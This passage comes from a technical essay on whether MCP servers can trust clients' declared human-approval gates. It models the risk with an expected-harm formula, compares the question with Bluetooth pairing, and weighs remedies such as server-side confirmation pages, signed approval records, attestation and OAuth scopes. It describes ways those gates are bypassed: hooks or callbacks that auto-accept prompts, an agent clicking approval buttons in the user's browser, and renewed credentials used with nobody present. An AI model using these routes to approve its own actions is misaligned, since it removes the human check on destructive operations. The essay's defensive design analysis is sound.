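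An MCP client could in principle hold a server's question overnight too, since the server keeps nothing open while it waits. But the specification recommends that the server's record of the question expire quickly, so by morning the server would probably have to ask again.

### How much trust an action needs

A server doesn't have to be certain that a declaration is true. It can allow an action if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

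B > r × H × (1 − q × c)

- B is the benefit of the action.
- r is the chance that the action is harmful.
- H is the harm it does in that case.
- q is the chance that a declared approval gate is real, so that a person sees the question and can refuse.
- c is the chance that this person catches the harm. (In the earlier formula for refusing a drop, c stood for a cost.)

A harmful action gets stopped only if the gate is real and the person catches the problem, so the formula multiplies q by c.

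Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 1, one action in 1,000 is harmful, the harm is 5,000 times the benefit, and people catch 90% of harmful actions.

| Chance that the gate is real (q) | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Allow |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | Allow |
| 0.7 | 1.85 | Refuse |
| 0 | 5.00 | Refuse |

The server should allow the action only if q is above about 0.89. A chain of gateways could easily push q below that. If each link passes on an accurate declaration 95% of the time, q is about 0.90 after two links and 0.86 after three.

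With these values, the declaration affects the decision only when an action's harm is between 1,000 and 10,000. The server should allow any action below that range, even with no gate. It should refuse any action above it, even if the gate is certainly real, because people miss one harmful action in ten. A backup that reduces the harm below 1,000 makes the declaration irrelevant.

That range shrinks quickly if people are less attentive. If they catch only 14% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the upper limit falls from 10,000 to about 1,160. If they catch 76%, as Hossain and colleagues measured with their best display, the limit is about 4,170, so the server should still refuse the action in the table. Verifying declarations is worth much more when the people answering the questions catch most mistakes.

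Nobody seems to have measured q. A server's operator could roughly estimate it from response times, since an "accept" that arrives within a twentieth of a second almost certainly came from software. A slower answer is only weak evidence that a person responded, because software can also delay its answer.

The rule also treats q and r as unrelated. Imagine 10,000 calls that declare elicitation, of which 1,000 have no real gate and 10 are harmful. If the harmful calls are spread evenly, one of them has no gate, people stop about eight, and the expected harm per call is 0.95. If half of the harmful calls come from clients without a gate, people stop only 4.5, and the expected harm per call rises to 2.75. This could easily happen, because a client that accepts everything automatically probably has nobody watching for other mistakes. An average is also no use against someone who deliberately sends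 false declarations.

Applying the rule can also change q. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 calls that declare elicitation have a real gate, so the server allows all 1,000 and refuses calls that don't declare it. Some developers respond by adding a callback that accepts everything, so another 100 calls declare elicitation without a real gate. This lowers q from 0.9 to about 0.82 (900 of 1,100), and the server should now refuse all 1,100.

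Several other considerations are missing. People take time to answer prompts and sometimes refuse harmless actions. Refusals can push owners toward less safe workarounds. The action may benefit one person and harm others, as when the build job's owner saves an hour and the customers lose their records. An average is a poor guide to a loss that a company might not survive. The server may have better options than allowing or refusing the whole action, such as keeping a dropped database for a week before deleting it.

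### How Bluetooth handles weak declarations

Bluetooth has relied on devices to declare their own displays and buttons since 2007. When two devices pair, each declares whether it has a screen, a keyboard, yes-or-no buttons, or none of these. The Bluetooth Core Specification sets out which pairing method follows from each combination. Leaving aside devices that exchange data by another route, such as a tap, the main outcomes are:

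| What the devices declare | What people do | Resulting link |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a screen and yes-or-no buttons | Compare a six-digit number on the two screens | Authenticated |
| One has a screen and the other has a keyboard | Type the number from one device into the other | Authenticated |
| At least one has no screen or buttons | Compare nothing, a method called Just Works | Unauthenticated |

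An unauthenticated link is still encrypted, but it doesn't protect against a third device placed between the two that are connecting. A device with a weak declaration, such as a headset with no screen, can connect and play music, but a service that handles more sensitive data can require an authenticated link.

An MCP server could grade approvals similarly. It could let any client list databases, accept a client's form as approval for dropping a test database, and require stronger evidence before dropping "customers". MCP has no standard grades, so each server's author would have to define them.

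If one Bluetooth device falsely declares that it has a screen and confirms the number automatically, the person holding the other device still sees a number and can notice that they have nothing to compare it with. An MCP server lacks this check because it has no screen of its own in front of the user. It relies on the client to show the question and return the answer.

Bluetooth also includes the declarations in the calculation that confirms the new key, so pairing fails if someone alters them on the way. This check can't detect a declaration that was false when the device sent it. A person who correctly pairs two devices has confirmed which devices they are, but hasn't agreed to all the commands one might later send the other.

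### Better evidence than a declaration

Several remedies could give a server more to rely on, but they prove different things:

| Remedy | What it proves | Available for MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation on the server's own page | Someone signed in as the user approved in a browser | Yes |
| Conformance tests | A software library handled the tested messages correctly | Yes, for libraries |
| Signed approval records | The holder of a particular key approved this exact action | No standard format |
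| Attested clients | A known, unmodified program made the call | No standard method |
| Authenticated accounts | The caller has credentials that permit the action | Yes |

With URL-mode elicitation, the server has to wait for the click on its own page and shouldn't count the client's "accept". In Claude Code, for example, a hook can accept a URL request for the user, and the page then never opens.

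The Model Context Protocol suggests checking who opened the page by comparing the account signed in to the browser with the account the client is using, so a colleague who opens the link can't approve the drop by mistake. The client must open the page in a way that prevents the model from inspecting it. An agent that controls the user's browser by other means could still click the button, but the server can make that harder by asking for a fingerprint or PIN at each approval. These measures don't show that the person understood what they were approving.

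**Conformance tests.** Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* starts a test server, runs a client against it, records the messages and compares them with the specification. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires official libraries in the top tier to pass every applicable test and those in the second tier to pass 80%. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the Ruby library, which passed 83.3% of the server tests in March 2026, later passed all the server and client tests for the June and November 2025 versions of the protocol.

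These tests are good at finding wrong formats, and a test like koic's can catch a mixed-up declaration, but they can't find an overstated one. The framework starts the client with a command and records its messages, so a callback that accepts everything could look the same as a dialog. The tiers also apply to libraries, not to the applications built with them, and the AWS samples show how a developer can use a working library to accept a deletion without asking anyone.

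**Signed approval records.** The approver's device could sign a record of what they approved, and the server could check the signature before running the action. For the drop, an invented record might look like this:

```json
{
  "approver": "dana@example.com",
  "tool": "drop-database",
  "arguments": { "database": "customers" },
  "textShown": "Delete the LIVE database 'customers'?",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T09:05:00Z",
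  "singleUseId": "7f3a91",
  "signature": "(made with the approver's key)"
}
```

The arguments and the single-use identifier limit the approval to one drop of one database. A gateway can pass the record along but can't change it without invalidating the signature, which would solve most of the problem with relayed approvals. Similarly, EU rules already require the code that authorizes an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee.

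How much the signature proves depends on how well the key is protected. If the client's software can use the key at any time, a callback that accepts every request can also sign every acceptance. A signature from a key on the approver's phone that requires a fingerprint for each use would be much better evidence that a person was involved. The signed record can still contain a misleading description, and it shows what the device was supposed to display, not what the person read.

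**Attested clients.** With attestation, a device or its manufacturer certifies which program is running. Apple and Google offer this for phone apps, so a bank's server can check that a request comes from the bank's genuine app. An MCP server could use something similar to accept only clients whose dialogs its operator trusts.

Attestation would help against modified or imitation clients, but a genuine client can have unsafe settings. An unmodified copy of Claude Code would pass the check even if its owner had added a hook that accepts every question. To catch this, the attestation would have to cover the settings as well as the program. It would also shut out people who write their own clients, including those who do so carefully.

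Giving each registered client its own password, called a client secret, proves less. Anthropic documents how to supply Claude Code's client secret through an environment variable in automated builds. If the desktop application and the build job share a secret, the server can't use it to tell them apart.

A server can ignore the declaration and check what the caller's authenticated account is allowed to do, which is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's sense of "capability".

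In Claude Code, an owner can limit which OAuth scopes the program requests from a server, for example to those the company's security team has approved. If the server rejects a call that needs a wider scope, Claude Code signs in again with the same limited scopes. But Anthropic describes this as a setting in the client, which its owner can widen, so the company also needs to limit the scopes on the service that issues the credentials.

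Signing in doesn't prove that a person is still there. If the service allows it, Claude Code requests permission to renew its access without another browser sign-in. A developer who signs in at nine in the morning may therefore leave credentials that an agent can use at midnight. To guard against this, the company can have the server require a new confirmation on the server's own page before it lets a developer's account drop "customers".
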